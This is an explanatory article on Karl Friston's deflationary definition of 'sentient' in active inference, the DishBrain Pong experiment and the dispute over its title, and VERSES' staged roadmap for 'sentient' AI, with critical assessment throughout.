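# Karl Friston's use of "sentient" in active inference, and its critics

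## What active inference is, and how "sentient" was defined by 2020

In philosophy and animal ethics, sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as seeing red or being in pain. Some writers restrict it to experiences that feel good or bad, and arguments about which animals deserve moral consideration often depend on which animals are sentient. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, uses the word in a much weaker sense. In the papers he and various co-authors have written on active inference, their account of how organisms perceive and act, a system is sentient if it responds to what reaches its senses, whether or not it feels anything.

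Both senses of "sentient", feeling and responsiveness to stimuli, are older than active inference. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, adopts the feeling sense, from the Latin *sentire*, and adds that feelings are inherently pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. Nineteenth-century physiologists sometimes meant only responsiveness to stimuli. Thompson's example is Michael Foster's physiology textbook, which in 1883 described a stimulus "being brought to bear on some sentient surface". Thompson sets this sense aside as a different concept, unless someone can show that responding to a stimulus already involves responding to pleasure or displeasure. A reader today who meets "sentient" undefined will probably take it in the feeling sense.

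### From a boundary to a belief

Active inference rests on the free energy principle, a more general claim about any "thing" that keeps returning to a characteristic range of states while exchanging energy or matter with its surroundings. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) write in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that such a thing "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference", that is, revising probabilities in the light of evidence. This is a claim about how the thing can be described, and people disagree about how literally to take the description.

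On Friston's account, a thing needs a boundary, which he describes as a Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term for a set of variables that separates one part of a network from the rest, so that once you know the state of the blanket, knowing the state of the outside adds no information about the inside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which affect the inside but are not directly affected by it, and active states, which affect the outside but are not directly affected by it. The standard example, which Friston (2013) uses in *Life as we know it*, is a cell, whose surface separates its internal chemistry from the surrounding fluid. A candle flame has no blanket, according to Friston, because the gas streaming off it destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once.

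For every state of the blanket there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over possible external states. An observer who knew how the two were paired could work out the distribution from the average internal state. Friston calls that distribution a Bayesian belief, which need not be conscious or expressible in words. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, think it "perfectly sensible" to say that a bacterium has Bayesian beliefs about its surroundings. *Immunoceptive inference* (2021), a paper on psychiatric disorders and immunity, concedes that some of this vocabulary may seem "somewhat anthropomorphic" and attributes that to the theory's origins in work on the human brain.

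Evidence affects a belief only through a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. It normally has two parts: a prior (how probable each cause is before any observation) and a likelihood (how probable the observation is given each cause). A statistician chooses such a model and writes it down, but a cell does not, which is why Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, prefers to say that a system *is* a model of its world. The long-run statistics of the system and its surroundings serve as the model, and the system's internal states do not represent it.

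Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of an observation under the model. Its average over time equals entropy, a measure of how widely a system's states scatter, so an organism that keeps its average surprisal low stays within the narrow range of conditions in which it can live. Computing surprisal requires adding up the probabilities of every way the observation could have arisen, and for most realistic systems that sum cannot feasibly be computed. In a 2020 interview with the magazine Nautilus, Friston credited the physicist Richard Feynman with replacing "an impossible integration problem with a tractable optimization problem". The quantity to optimize is variational free energy, which is never smaller than surprisal. As *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out, it is not a physical free energy; the term rests on an analogy.

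Write $x$ for the hidden cause, $o$ for the observation, $p$ for the generative model and $q$ for the current belief. Then

$$F = \underbrace{D_{KL}[\,q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\,]}_{\text{complexity}} \; - \; \underbrace{E_q[\,\ln p(o \mid x)\,]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy measures how well the belief accounts for the observation. (Friston's papers often flip the sign of accuracy, call it inaccuracy and add it.) Free energy also equals surprisal plus the divergence between the belief $q$ and the exact Bayesian answer. That divergence is never negative, so free energy cannot be lower than surprisal, and the two are equal only when $q$ is the exact Bayesian answer.

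### A ball on the left or the right

Suppose a ball is on the left or on the right, with a prior probability of 0.5 for each, and a signal reports the side correctly with probability 0.8. The signal comes up "left". Under the model, that signal had probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprisal is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Here is the free energy of three possible beliefs:

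| Belief that the ball is on the left | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the prior) | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (Bayes' rule) | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 (certainty) | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

Moving the belief from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.193 nats of complexity and reduces inaccuracy by 0.416 nats. Free energy falls from 0.916 to 0.693, which is the surprisal and therefore the lowest value any belief can reach. Moving to certainty would fit the signal more closely, but the extra complexity would bring free energy back up to 0.916.

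So far the example has covered only perception. If the belief stays at 0.8 but the signal is "right", the inaccuracy rises to 1.332 and the free energy to 1.525. Revising the belief to 0.2 brings free energy back down to 0.693. Acting can do the same, since pushing the ball to the left changes the signal to "left" while the belief stays at 0.8. In Friston's equations, action reduces free energy only through the accuracy term, because it changes the input and not the belief.

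With an even prior the two remedies are equally good. With a lopsided one they are not. If the prior for "left" is 0.9, a "left" signal carries a surprisal of 0.301 and a "right" signal 1.347, and no revision of belief can close that gap, because surprisal is a floor. Only a change in the signal will. This is how the theory accommodates goals, as strong prior expectations that action then makes true. Friston's illustration for Nautilus was a thermostat: if it could have beliefs, 22 degrees would be what it expected, any other reading would be surprising, and switching on the heating would remove the surprise. (Planning several steps ahead requires a further quantity, expected free energy, which scores whole courses of action.)

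None of these quantities refers to experience, and a few lines of code can compute all of them.

### "Sentient" before the definition

In 2013 Friston was still writing of "apparently inferential or mindful behaviour". He was using "sentient" by 2017 at the latest, when *Sentient Self-Organization* (Sengupta and Friston, 2017) used it in the title and abstract without defining it. Sengupta and Friston simulated two fields, one for an agent's internal states and one for its environment, which could affect each other only through a sensory field and an active field, together called the blanket. With a coupling strength of 0.003, the internal and environmental fields diverged exponentially. Raising the coupling to 0.3 kept the gap between them constant. Simplifying the blanket's behaviour synchronised them even at 0.003. Sengupta and Friston argued that an agent needs this synchrony to infer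 anything about its environment, and that "sentient dynamics" therefore depend on it.

A year later, in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, Friston (2018) called a virus and a vegan "two sorts of sentient creatures" but argued that viruses are not conscious, because they do not model the consequences of their actions. A creature can therefore be sentient in this sense without having any experience. The paper's glossary makes this less clear, because it defines consciousness as "the process of (approximate Bayesian) inference", which a virus also performs on Friston's account.

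The 2019 monograph comes closest to an earlier definition. In it, Friston describes internal states as "sensing" or "tracking" external ones through the blanket and calls this a "notion of sentience". He quantifies this in a section titled "Simulating sentience", which measures how well the internal electrochemical states of a virus-like cluster in a simulated soup of particles predicted the motion of the particles around it. Over 512 seconds of simulated time, the real motion stayed almost entirely inside the 90% confidence band computed from the internal states. Friston had picked the pattern of motion that correlated best with the internal states, which makes the result look stronger, but he reports that many of the other 23 patterns also correlated very highly.

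Under the theory, tracking is hardly a more demanding condition than responsiveness. Friston argues that any system with a Markov blanket will track its surroundings in this sense once it has settled into its characteristic range of states.

### The 2020 definition

Friston, the philosopher Wanja Wiese and the sleep researcher Allan Hobson finally defined sentience explicitly. It is their paper's "primary target", and they use the word "in the sense of 'responsive to sensory impressions'". They exclude the philosophical sense, which is the capacity to experience subjectively, or to have "qualia", the felt qualities of experience. Sentience "simply implies" that some of the system's states are sensory ones. They conclude that the system meets the dictionary definition because the way the blanket divides up its states makes internal states respond to sensory ones.

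It follows that anything with a Markov blanket that includes sensory states is sentient, even if it has no nervous system or is not alive. A bacterium and a thermostat both qualify. So, it seems, does a drop of oil in water, Friston's example of a Markov blanket in the Nautilus interview. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), a later paper on the principle, says that sentient behaviour "can be so elemental as to be trivial".

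The journal *Entropy* published the anonymous referees' reports on Friston and colleagues' paper, and two referees raised opposite concerns about which systems have a Markov blanket. One asked whether "basically everything" has one, including collections of systems that do not interact. The other noted that a network in which every element connects to every other has none, and wondered how the theory could then address any consciousness in it.

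Systems that do not interact are awkward for the definition. A Markov blanket is defined by the absence of certain influences, and between two systems that never interact, all influences are absent. The independence condition therefore holds, even though neither system responds to the other. To make "responsive" follow from having a Markov blanket, one has to add that the sensory states affect the internal ones. Friston's diagrams always include an arrow for this influence, so the condition is easy to add, but it does not follow from statistical independence.

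### Sentience, consciousness and the future

After the disclaimer, Friston and colleagues say that sentience in their sense "may shed light on the origins of consciousness", and they give two reasons. First, calling a system conscious assumes that it can be described both from the outside and from its own point of view. Systems with a blanket already allow two descriptions, since their internal states follow physical dynamics and also stand for probabilities about something else. Second, such systems behave as if they had goals. This minimal goal-directedness could be a building block for representation and intentionality (the property of being about something), and so could help explain how conscious organisms evolved from non-conscious ones.

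They do not think that every system with a blanket is conscious. They think the likely candidates have beliefs that reach further into the future than those of the simple cases. They measure this reach by the time a system takes to settle back into its usual range of states from a given starting point. The sea slug *Aplysia*, pulling in its gill by reflex, settles quickly. "Politicians and pontiffs" take much longer and behave as though they were weighing the distant consequences of what they do.

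Two simulations illustrate the contrast. In one, a model arm produces something like handwriting by reflex, as its joints move to produce the sensations that an internal rhythm predicts. In the other, an agent looks at a picture of a face that might be upright, inverted or rotated, and chooses each of eight eye movements according to how much uncertainty it should remove. Both systems are sentient by the 2020 definition, but only the second compares possible futures before it acts. Friston and colleagues suggest that this comparison may be a better dividing line than the length of the forecast, because even a thermostat's behaviour extends over some time.

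The referee who had asked about "basically everything" objected that nothing in the mathematics implies that consciousness begins with complex models, and that Friston and colleagues had added that requirement from outside. The published paper now notes that its categories imply no "phase transition" between unconscious and conscious systems. The referee also found the disclaimer inconsistent with later pages that make strong claims about qualia, and the final text is still open to that objection. It describes qualia as "just Bayesian beliefs", and its conclusion says that if there is any philosophical sentience in play, it is "more likely to be an attribute of belief updating". The 2020 disclaimer therefore settles only what "sentient" means, and the paper still says a good deal about experience in other terms. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms had already tied consciousness more closely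 to the theory in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), which describes consciousness as "quintessentially affective" and looks for its basis in free-energy minimization.

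## The DishBrain experiment and the dispute over its title, 2021 to 2023

Friston's usage reached a much larger audience in October 2022, when *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reported that brain cells in a dish had improved at a simulated game of Pong, in which a player slides a paddle to return a ball. The team, which included Friston among its ten authors, called the system DishBrain. Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, said in a radio report by Michigan Public (2022) that the question was whether cells that "know the outcome of their actions" would change their behaviour in a goal-directed way.

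### How a dish of neurons plays Pong

The team grew a single layer of roughly a million cells on a chip with about 26,000 electrodes. Some cultures used cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, and others used human cortical neurons grown from stem cells.

The choice among eight of the electrodes indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. Every 10 milliseconds, software counted the neurons' electrical spikes in two "motor regions" elsewhere on the chip. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. In pilot tests, dishes with no cells had seemed to play, and the team suspected that the chip was recording its own pulses as neural activity. In the main experiment, the software therefore ignored the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse.

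When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes fired together at 100 pulses per second for 100 milliseconds. When it missed, random electrodes fired at random moments and at twice the voltage, averaging 5 pulses per second for four seconds. After a further four-second pause, the ball started again in a random direction. The cultures received no other reward or punishment.

The free energy principle offers an explanation for why neurons should "prefer" one kind of pulse to another. Random pulses are unpredictable, so the culture can keep surprisal low only by acting. A culture that minimizes free energy should therefore settle into patterns of firing that put the paddle in front of the ball, because those patterns lead to input it can predict.

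### How much the cultures improved

The main test covered 399 20-minute sessions. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen, using the average number of hits before a miss, which they call rally length. They used three kinds of control: dishes of growth medium without cells, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and a simulation that moved the paddle by random noise. The figures below come from the paper's supplementary tables.

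| Group | Sessions | Hits per rally, first 5 min | Hits per rally, next 15 min | First ball missed, next 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cells | 138 (11 cultures) | 0.674 | 1.129 | 48% |
| Mouse cells | 101 (9 cultures) | 0.780 | 1.020 | 50% |
| Medium only | 80 (6 chips) | 0.900 | 0.872 | 53% |
| Living cells, no stimulation | 42 (20 cultures) | 0.765 | 0.815 | 57% |
| Simulated noise | 38 (3 random seeds) | 0.832 | 0.801 | 56% |

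Only the living cultures that were playing the game improved significantly. By the last fifteen minutes, both human and mouse cultures had longer rallies than every control group. The simulated paddle moved the most but performed no better than the other controls, so paddle speed does not explain the difference.

The effect is small, though. Every rally ends in a miss, so an average of 1.129 hits per rally means that the human cultures returned roughly 53% of the balls. Dishes with no cells returned about 47%. The human cultures had also started at around 40%, significantly below both the cell-free dishes and the simulation, so about half of their gain only brought them up to where the cell-free dishes had begun. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the poor start might reflect "maladaptive control" or perhaps exploration. Whatever the cause, the learning looks larger when measured by the human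 cultures' own improvement than by their final lead over the controls.

This version of Pong is also easy. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, a Cognitive Wonderland commentary prompted by a later demonstration with the video game Doom, notes that the paddle appears to move faster than the ball. If so, a player could return every shot by always moving towards the ball. The cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is all such a player would need.

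### Sessions or cultures?

The statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. The main analysis treated all 399 sessions as independent, as shown by its error term, which has 394 degrees of freedom (399 sessions minus five groups). But the 138 sessions with human cells came from only 11 cultures, and a culture that is unusually active or unevenly spread across its chip will probably affect all its sessions in the same way.

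Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, describes the same problem in studies that take many measurements from one mouse and count each as a separate animal, which makes false positives more likely. In its *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication*, the neuroscientist Peter Kind recommends mixed models, which estimate variation within and between animals separately. The same method would work for cultures.

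The improvement in the human cultures may well hold up in an analysis at the level of cultures, because the change is large compared with the controls. But the reported p-value, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, is not a credible measure of the strength of the evidence. The mouse cultures' smaller lead over the cell-free dishes, 0.148 hits per rally, is less likely to hold up. Kagan and colleagues deposited the data publicly, so anyone can run this analysis.

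They also did not randomize the experiments or blind the experimenters to condition, arguing that the controlled set-up left no room for experimenter bias, though they hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

### Was it the unpredictability?

A second test, of 486 sessions over three days, varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the standard signals. A silent group received no stimulation for the same length of time after a miss, and no special signal after a hit. In the no-feedback group, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play went on.

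In the last fifteen minutes, rallies under standard feedback were 43% longer than when the cultures were at rest. With silence the gain was 21%, and with no feedback 8%. Only the standard group improved significantly over the session. Information about the ball was therefore not enough, and the consequences of a hit or miss made a difference. (A gain over rest is not by itself a sign of learning: in another comparison, dishes of medium alone scored 14% above the rest baseline, and dishes of kidney cells 19%.)

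It is harder to say whether unpredictability was what mattered, because the signal for a miss differed from the signal for a hit in voltage, pulse rate and duration as well as in randomness. The neuroscientist Takuya Isomura, interviewed for Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, said it was not yet clear whether the neurons were making their environment predictable or responding to something else in the signals. Isomura co-wrote a 2018 paper with Friston arguing that cultured networks minimize free energy, so he is hardly hostile to the theory.

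Kagan and colleagues also discuss a plainer explanation of the Pong result. Rapid, synchronized pulses after a hit could strengthen whatever connections were active, while strong, scattered pulses after a miss could disrupt them. Patterns that produce hits would then last longer than patterns that produce misses. The researchers present this as a possible mechanism by which free energy falls, and the two accounts are compatible. But one could predict the result from this mechanism without the free energy principle. To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to keep the voltage, rate and duration of the pulses the same after every miss and vary only whether their pattern was random.

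The team also looked for free energy in the recordings. Without a generative model for the cultures, they could not compute surprisal, so they used the entropy of the neurons' firing as a proxy. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random stimulation. The rise is weak evidence for the free energy principle, because four seconds of strong random pulses would probably disorder the firing whether or not the principle is true.

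The silent group's results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Silence raised entropy more than random stimulation did. The measure, adjusted for the number of spikes, rose from 0.0028 to 0.0052 in the silent group and from 0.0030 to 0.0045 in the standard group. If cultures learn to avoid whatever raises their entropy, the silent group should have learned more than the standard group, but it learned less. Kagan and colleagues reply that the entropy of a culture's firing need not match the entropy of its input, and that silence still ends with the ball setting off in a random direction. That is reasonable, but if firing entropy does not track the unpredictability of the input, it is not a good stand-in for surprisal. They describe the support for the theory as "not conclusive" and add that minimizing entropy may be too simple an account of adaptive behaviour.

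The learning also did not clearly last between sessions. The researchers write that improvement within a session was "well established", but that cultures appeared to learn the game again each time. They think this is to be expected because cortical cells are not specialized for long-term memory.

### Earlier and later experiments

Kagan and colleagues claimed to be the first to establish goal-directed adaptive behaviour in cultured neurons, which is hard to reconcile with earlier work. In 2008 the neuroengineer Steve Potter and colleagues reported learning and goal-directed behaviour in cultured rat neurons. According to the review *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, one of their systems trained a network to steer a robotic drawing arm in a chosen direction. Thomas DeMarse had used cultured neurons to control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. The DishBrain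 paper cites Potter's group, including a 2008 paper with "goal-directed learning task" in its title, but mainly for showing that feedback changes a network's connections. Potter told Scientific American that DishBrain improved on earlier work by using human cells and better technology and analysis, with thousands of electrodes instead of dozens.

The most ambitious follow-up, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), compared DishBrain sessions with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. A culture got through about 69 rallies in 20 minutes, so the study limited each algorithm to 70. Within that limit, the cultures had the longest average rallies, whether the algorithms received an image of the game or only the position of the ball. But none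 of the algorithms improved significantly in rally length over 70 rallies, so they had barely begun to learn. Given tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures. The comparison is good evidence that the cultures learn from few examples. It does not bear on sentience, and it is not an independent replication, because the team came largely from Cortical Labs and used the same system.

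Other analyses examine activity inside the cultures during play. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes work by Habibollahi and colleagues on criticality, a state in which activity neither dies out nor spreads without limit. Networks moved closer to that state during the game but still needed feedback about the task to learn, which is consistent with the 2022 feedback test. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* analyzes 437 sessions from 24 DishBrain cultures to look for patterns of connection that distinguish successful from unsuccessful learning. Some sessions evidently went poorly, which group averages can hide.

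### The word in the title

Kagan and colleagues cite the 2020 definition in their introduction and propose that the cultures would meet it, but they omit the accompanying disclaimer about subjective experience. The abstract does not contain the word "sentience", so someone who reads only the title and abstract will not learn what the word means in the paper.

The game was not needed to show sentience under the 2020 definition, because a culture that fires when an electrode pulses is already responsive to sensory impressions. Even the no-feedback cultures, which did not learn, meet that definition. Kagan and colleagues require somewhat more, adding the words "through adaptive internal processes". They also say that sentient behaviour in an intelligent system requires learning how the system and its surroundings affect each other, and inferring what its actions will do. The Pong results are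 some evidence of that learning but much weaker evidence of the inference, since strengthening and disrupting connections could produce the same improvement without it.

Not everyone who liked the experiment accepted the word "sentient". Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, called the work "robustly conducted" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), but described the results as unsurprising and as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". The neurologist Steven Novella was blunter in *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022), published on The NESS, the site of a sceptics' society. He accepted that the network had learned, performing "better than chance, but otherwise not very well", but objected that it was never thinking or feeling anything.

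Some of the press repeated the word "sentient" from the paper's title. AFP's *'Sentient' brain cells in dish* (2022) put it in quotation marks. Middleton, Shaw and Hellewell's *Neurons play Pong*, in the Morning Star, also used quotation marks in its headline, which mentions "the edge of 'sentience'". *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, an announcement from Monash University, where several of the authors worked, did not use the word. Scientific American's headline also left it out, and Kagan told the magazine that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness.

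### The exchange in *Neuron*

In March 2023 *Neuron* published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter from 30 researchers (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They said that the DishBrain paper had met with enthusiasm in the media and a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community", which they considered legitimate. They objected mainly to the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". According to the letter's declaration of interests, two of the 30 wrote it and the others signed and commented.

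Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023). They said that their intention in using "sentience" had been "deflationary and principled". They argued that work on the free energy principle already gives technical meanings to "surprise", "uncertainty" and "belief", and that "sentience" belongs with these terms. They rejected the charge that their terms were unsupported, noting that other researchers had found the definition useful and that "intelligence" alone has at least 71 published definitions.

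This is a fair answer to the charge that the meaning was invented to suit the experiment, because the definition predates the paper by two years. It is a weaker defence of the title. If "sentience" means only responsiveness, the title describes a property that nobody doubted living neurons had, and that a thermostat also has under the 2020 definition. The title sounds like a discovery only if the reader takes the word to mean feeling, which the experiment did not test for.

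Kagan and colleagues responded to the charge of overselling by saying that they had briefed experienced science reporters, made no claims about curing disease, and presented more complex applications as future work. They added that less than 9% of the response to their work was negative. But Balci and colleagues had complained that the coverage was positive while many scientists objected, and a count of favourable reactions cannot show whether people understood the claim.

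Kagan and colleagues partly conceded the complaint about earlier work, acknowledging that their introduction lacked the citations the letter had identified and attributing this to lack of space. Lack of space explains the missing citations better than it explains the claim to be first. *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, a later review from Cortical Labs (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), credits several earlier closed-loop learning experiments, including those of Potter's group, while maintaining that few rigorous real-time systems exist.

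Both sides agreed that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debate. Kagan and colleagues said they had discussed the term with independent ethicists. But the term had already entered that debate. *Playing Brains*, an ethics paper on DishBrain, has "Silicon Sentience" in its subtitle.

### Definitions, titles and glossaries

The reply's account of the 2021 preprint works against its authors. They say that comments on the preprint led to improvements in the peer-reviewed version, "including a clear definition" of sentience. So early readers had seen the word without a clear definition, and had found this confusing enough that the authors changed the text. The published title still uses the word without defining it.

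Defining "sentience" in the introduction makes the paper's argument clear to those who read it, but it does not excuse the title, because titles also appear without their papers in headlines, search results and reference lists. A title cannot define every term, and scientists do use ordinary words in technical senses, as physicists do with "work" and "charm" without misleading anyone. But whether cultured human neurons could ever feel something is a serious question, and a reader might expect an experiment like this to address it. "Learn to control a simulated paddle" would have described the result without needing a definition.

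Kagan and colleagues proposed that future papers include glossaries, which journals should make room for, and that the field develop a shared set of standard definitions in the longer term. They invited other scientists to contribute to these definitions and mentioned a forthcoming paper with a glossary, on computing with brain organoids (small three-dimensional clusters of brain tissue). The shared definitions have taken longer. Cortical Labs' 2025 review uses "intelligence" in its title where the 2022 paper used "sentience", and in the same year Khajehnejad and colleagues still complained of "conflicting nomenclature" and "semantic confusion" in comparisons of biological and artificial learning.

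## Sentient behavior as a stage of artificial intelligence, from December 2022

Two months after the DishBrain paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead et al., 2022) described "sentient intelligence" as a stage in the development of AI. This white paper came from VERSES, which funded the work and hoped to sell software built on active inference. The company's founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, are among the 20 authors.

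### Five stages and two timetables

The stages run from the AI of 2022 to a planetary network of people and machines. The last two columns show how long Friston and colleagues allowed for each stage in December 2022 and in a January 2024 revision.

| Stage | What the AI does | 2022 timetable | 2024 timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0, systemic | Maps inputs to outputs so as to optimize a set score; includes deep learning | Already here | Already here |
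| S1, sentient | Holds beliefs about the world, and plans to learn more and to get what it prefers | 2 years | 6 months |
| S2, sophisticated | Plans around what it will come to know | 4 years | 1 year |
| S3, sympathetic | Models the minds of its users, of other AI and of itself | 8 years | 2 years |
| S4, shared | Emerges from networks of people and sympathetic AI | 16 years | 8 years |

Friston and colleagues equate the sophisticated stage with what people usually call artificial general intelligence, and the shared stage roughly with superintelligence. The original timetable therefore put general intelligence in December 2026, and the revised one put it in January 2025. It is unclear what was due on those dates. In 2022 the sentient stage already counted as "established" in theory and in small programs, so the two years allotted to it presumably referred to deployment at scale or to brain-like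 hardware.

In a footnote to the 2022 original, Friston and colleagues already explained their use of the word: "[W]e do not mean that sentient intelligent systems are necessarily conscious". They contrast their usage with the controversy over LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine had publicly called sentient six months earlier. The footnote is clearer than anything in the DishBrain paper, but "necessarily" leaves open that some such systems might be conscious. The section on ethics also leaves open whether a network of them would form "a new, collective mind".

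### What a sentient program has to do

The white paper still defines "sentient" as "responsive to sensory impressions", but a program needs much more than that to reach this stage. It must have explicit beliefs, meaning probabilities that it stores and updates, so that a user can look them up and see how confident it is. It must also plan, by comparing courses of action and choosing the one it expects to give it the most information and lead to the outcomes it prefers. These preferences are prior probabilities, as with the thermostat that "expects" 22 degrees.

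The score for a course of action is its expected free energy. In the notation of the ball example, with $u$ for the course of action and $c$ for the preferences,

$$G(u) = - \underbrace{E_q\big[\,D_{KL}[\,q(x \mid o,u)\,\|\,q(x \mid u)\,]\,\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}} \; - \; \underbrace{E_q[\,\ln p(o \mid c)\,]}_{\text{expected value}}$$

and lower is better. Information gain is how far the agent expects an observation to move its belief. Value is the log probability of the expected outcomes under its preferences. (An agent that is still learning its model has a further term for what it would learn about the model itself.)

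Suppose again that the ball is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that the agent can consult the signal that is correct with probability 0.8. The agent has no preferences, so the value term is the same whether it looks or not. If it doesn't look, its belief stays at 0.5 and it gains no information. If it looks, its belief moves to 0.8 for one side or the other, a gain of 0.193 nats either way. Looking therefore has the lower expected free energy, so the agent looks before it acts.

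The agent favors looking by a small margin, with a probability of about 55% under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities. A slight dislike of looking would reverse the choice. It would be enough for the agent to expect the outcome of not looking 1.21 times as strongly as it expects either signal. A second look is worth 0.126 nats, less than the first, because by then the agent is fairly sure where the ball is.

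The figure of 0.193 nats appeared earlier as the complexity term for moving the belief from 0.5 to 0.8. That change in belief counts as a penalty in variational free energy once the signal has arrived, but as a benefit in expected free energy while the agent is deciding whether to look. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, who also co-wrote the white paper, had pointed this out in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021). They showed that the natural extension of variational free energy into the future discourages exploration. The curiosity that Friston and colleagues call "an existential imperative" therefore comes from choosing expected free energy as the score, and does not follow from minimizing free energy alone.

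### What VERSES delivered

VERSES built programs along these lines. In June 2025 it announced AXIOM (Active eXpanding Inference with Object-centric Models), which represents a game as a set of objects and, according to the research paper's title, learns to play "in minutes" (VERSES, 2025). At a later workshop on active inference, VERSES presented robots that work without pre-training and agents that infer emotions.

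VERSES began selling its commercial product, Genius, in April 2025, aiming it at banks and asset managers. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives revenue of $417,932 and a net loss of $5.48 million for the last three months of 2025. René and Mapes resigned in February 2026, for personal reasons, according to VERSES (2026). On 18 June, VERSES (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and operations, citing limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product and the time it would need to reach revenue. Friston resigned as chief science officer. The exchange Cboe Canada suspended trading in the company's shares a day after the announcement, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026).

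The June statement calls VERSES a "cognitive computing company" and does not contain the word "sentient". VERSES's *Investor Resources* page also uses the phrase "cognitive computing company" and describes the products as "agentic software systems".

AXIOM and Genius look like attempts at the sentient stage, and the emotion-inferring agents look like a small part of the sympathetic stage. None of these systems resembles general intelligence, which was due in December 2026 even on the slower timetable. This counts against the timetable, but it is weak evidence against active inference as a theory, because companies fail for many reasons and this one ran out of money.

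### Rocks and deep learning

The stages are hard to reconcile with the theory behind them. In the white paper, Friston and colleagues write that "everything that exists can be described as engaging in inference", and that even the inside of a rock "knows" that its surroundings are well below the rock's melting point. They cite a result that all canonical neural networks minimize free energy, yet they put deep learning in the systemic stage, below sentience. They also put Bayesian reinforcement learning there, in which a program maximizes reward while keeping track of its uncertainty, although a few pages earlier they call it a special case of active inference. An image classifier responds to its input, so it should already be sentient by the definition they quote.

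The word "explicit" removes most of the contradiction. One can describe a rock or a classifier as having beliefs, but nobody built either to store a probability for each hidden state of the world and act to reduce its uncertainty. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, but those are probabilities of its outputs and need not include any explicit estimate of what caused its input. On this reading, the stages sort AI systems by how they were designed, which seems sensible. This still doesn't resolve the cases of Bayesian reinforcement learning, which has explicit beliefs about its environment and can act to improve them, and a culture of neurons, which nobody designed.

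### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

A year after the white paper, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues returned to the DishBrain cultures in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023). They acknowledge that some scientists had objected to calling the cultures' behaviour sentient, and they try to say what the word should exclude. The paper's 13 authors include Kagan and Adeel Razi, from the DishBrain team, and Isomura, who had been cautious about the experiment in *Scientific American*.

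Friston and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour. Reactive behaviour responds to the present input without anticipating anything. Thermostats behave this way, as do model-free reinforcement learners, programs that learn how much reward each action brings in each situation and pick the best. In sentient behaviour, the agent predicts what it would sense after each possible action and chooses by expected free energy. Insects might do this. Intentional behaviour adds a goal, a particular state of the world that the agent means to reach, and they think mammals might be capable of it. They say a baby "could not, by definition, act intentionally" because its model of the world is not precise enough.

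An intentional agent plans backwards from its goal. It lists every state from which one move would reach the goal, then every state from which one move would reach those, and continues until the list includes its present state. It adds a heavy penalty to the expected free energy of any move that leads off this chain of states, so it can pursue a distant goal while evaluating only its next move.

To apply this to the dish, Friston and colleagues simulated a player in a box five squares wide and six high. The ball moved diagonally, one square at a time, and the paddle was one square wide. The program received 30 on-off pixels. Its model represented the world as a loop of 40 hidden states, plus something with three settings, which were in fact left, right and stay. The model did not specify how any of this appeared on the pixels, or that the program controlled the paddle. After each miss, the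 program received random input, as many of the cultures had.

For the first 150 steps the agent missed every ball. Then it began to produce rallies of one to seven hits. It had learned that some states lead to unpredictable input, and it avoided those states when they were about to occur because they have high expected free energy. In a wider, lower box (eight by four) it took about twice as long to learn and never made more than four hits in a row. The researchers then gave it a goal by marking as intended the states in which the paddle meets the ball. In the same difficult box it reached rallies of four to six hits within about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after three minutes.

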